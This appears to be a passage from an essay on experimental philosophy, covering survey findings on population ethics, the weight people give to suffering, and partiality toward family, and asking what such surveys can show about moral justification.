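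Participants gave extra weight to suffering when they judged a population of fixed size. In one experiment, the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense. On average, participants thought about 62% of people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence, though the most common answer was 51%. Under the total rule, which subtracts total suffering from total happiness, anything above 50% is enough.

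Other participants said how much of each person's life would have to be happy, and their average answer was almost the same, at 60%. People apparently weigh good and bad across lives in much the same way as within one, which is the comparison Sidgwick made and Taurek rejected. This result also suggests that the extra weight on suffering isn't simply priority to the worse off, because nobody is worse off than anyone else when every life contains the same mixture of good and bad.

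Intuitions about numbers were less consistent. Participants preferred populations with more total wellbeing, but also those with a higher average. They sometimes favoured adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, as in Parfit's case of the tyrants. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they preferred the higher total more strongly. Many people's first reactions therefore support judging populations by their average wellbeing, a rule most philosophers reject. The economist David Reinstein, who summarised two reviews of the paper, called it a strong start that needs follow-up, and thought we can't yet be reasonably confident about what the general population thinks.

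### From what people think to what they owe

Griffin's claim that morality can't require what is beyond the motivation of a normal human being is partly a claim about psychology. But surveys of what people do now are weak evidence of what they could do. Cappelen and colleagues found that people with more experience of democracy were more impartial, both across age groups within countries and among migrants from different countries who lived in the same place. If democracy is the cause, people's partiality can change within a lifetime. The finding is fragile, because it depends on how the researchers corrected answers that seemed to be recorded the wrong way round.

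The social disadvantages of impartiality also affect how well it would work. If people trust and cooperate less with those who treat everyone alike, consequentialists have another reason to be loyal friends, much like the reasons Railton gives for Juan's devotion to Linda. But these disadvantages may depend on how unusual impartiality is. The kidney donors whose partners were also generous seemed to suffer little or no social harm, so a more impartial society might not see the losses suggested by experiments in the present one.

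Research can also show that some intuitions are unreliable. Caviola and colleagues mention a study in which people preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, and another in which people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as 200,000. These results support Huemer's warning about intuitions that involve very large populations. The preference for saving the 225 weakens when people think about it, so it is probably a mistake. Partiality to family is harder to dismiss this way, because it appears in nearly every country and also when interviewers explicitly ask what is right. But evolution might explain such wide agreement whether or not the shared view is true.

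In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether utilitarianism or our intuitions are at fault when the two conflict. Counting the people who share an intuition can't answer this, because a survey in ancient Greece might well have found broad support for infanticide. We would need some further reason to trust the judgements a survey records.

The experiments also can't show what justifies partiality, if people are right about it. Someone who thinks family ties are basic reasons to help and a rule consequentialist like Hooker would both expect participants to think less of John for passing over his cousin, and to object when a professor favours a relative. They disagree about why John should help his cousin, but participants can give identical ratings while holding either view.
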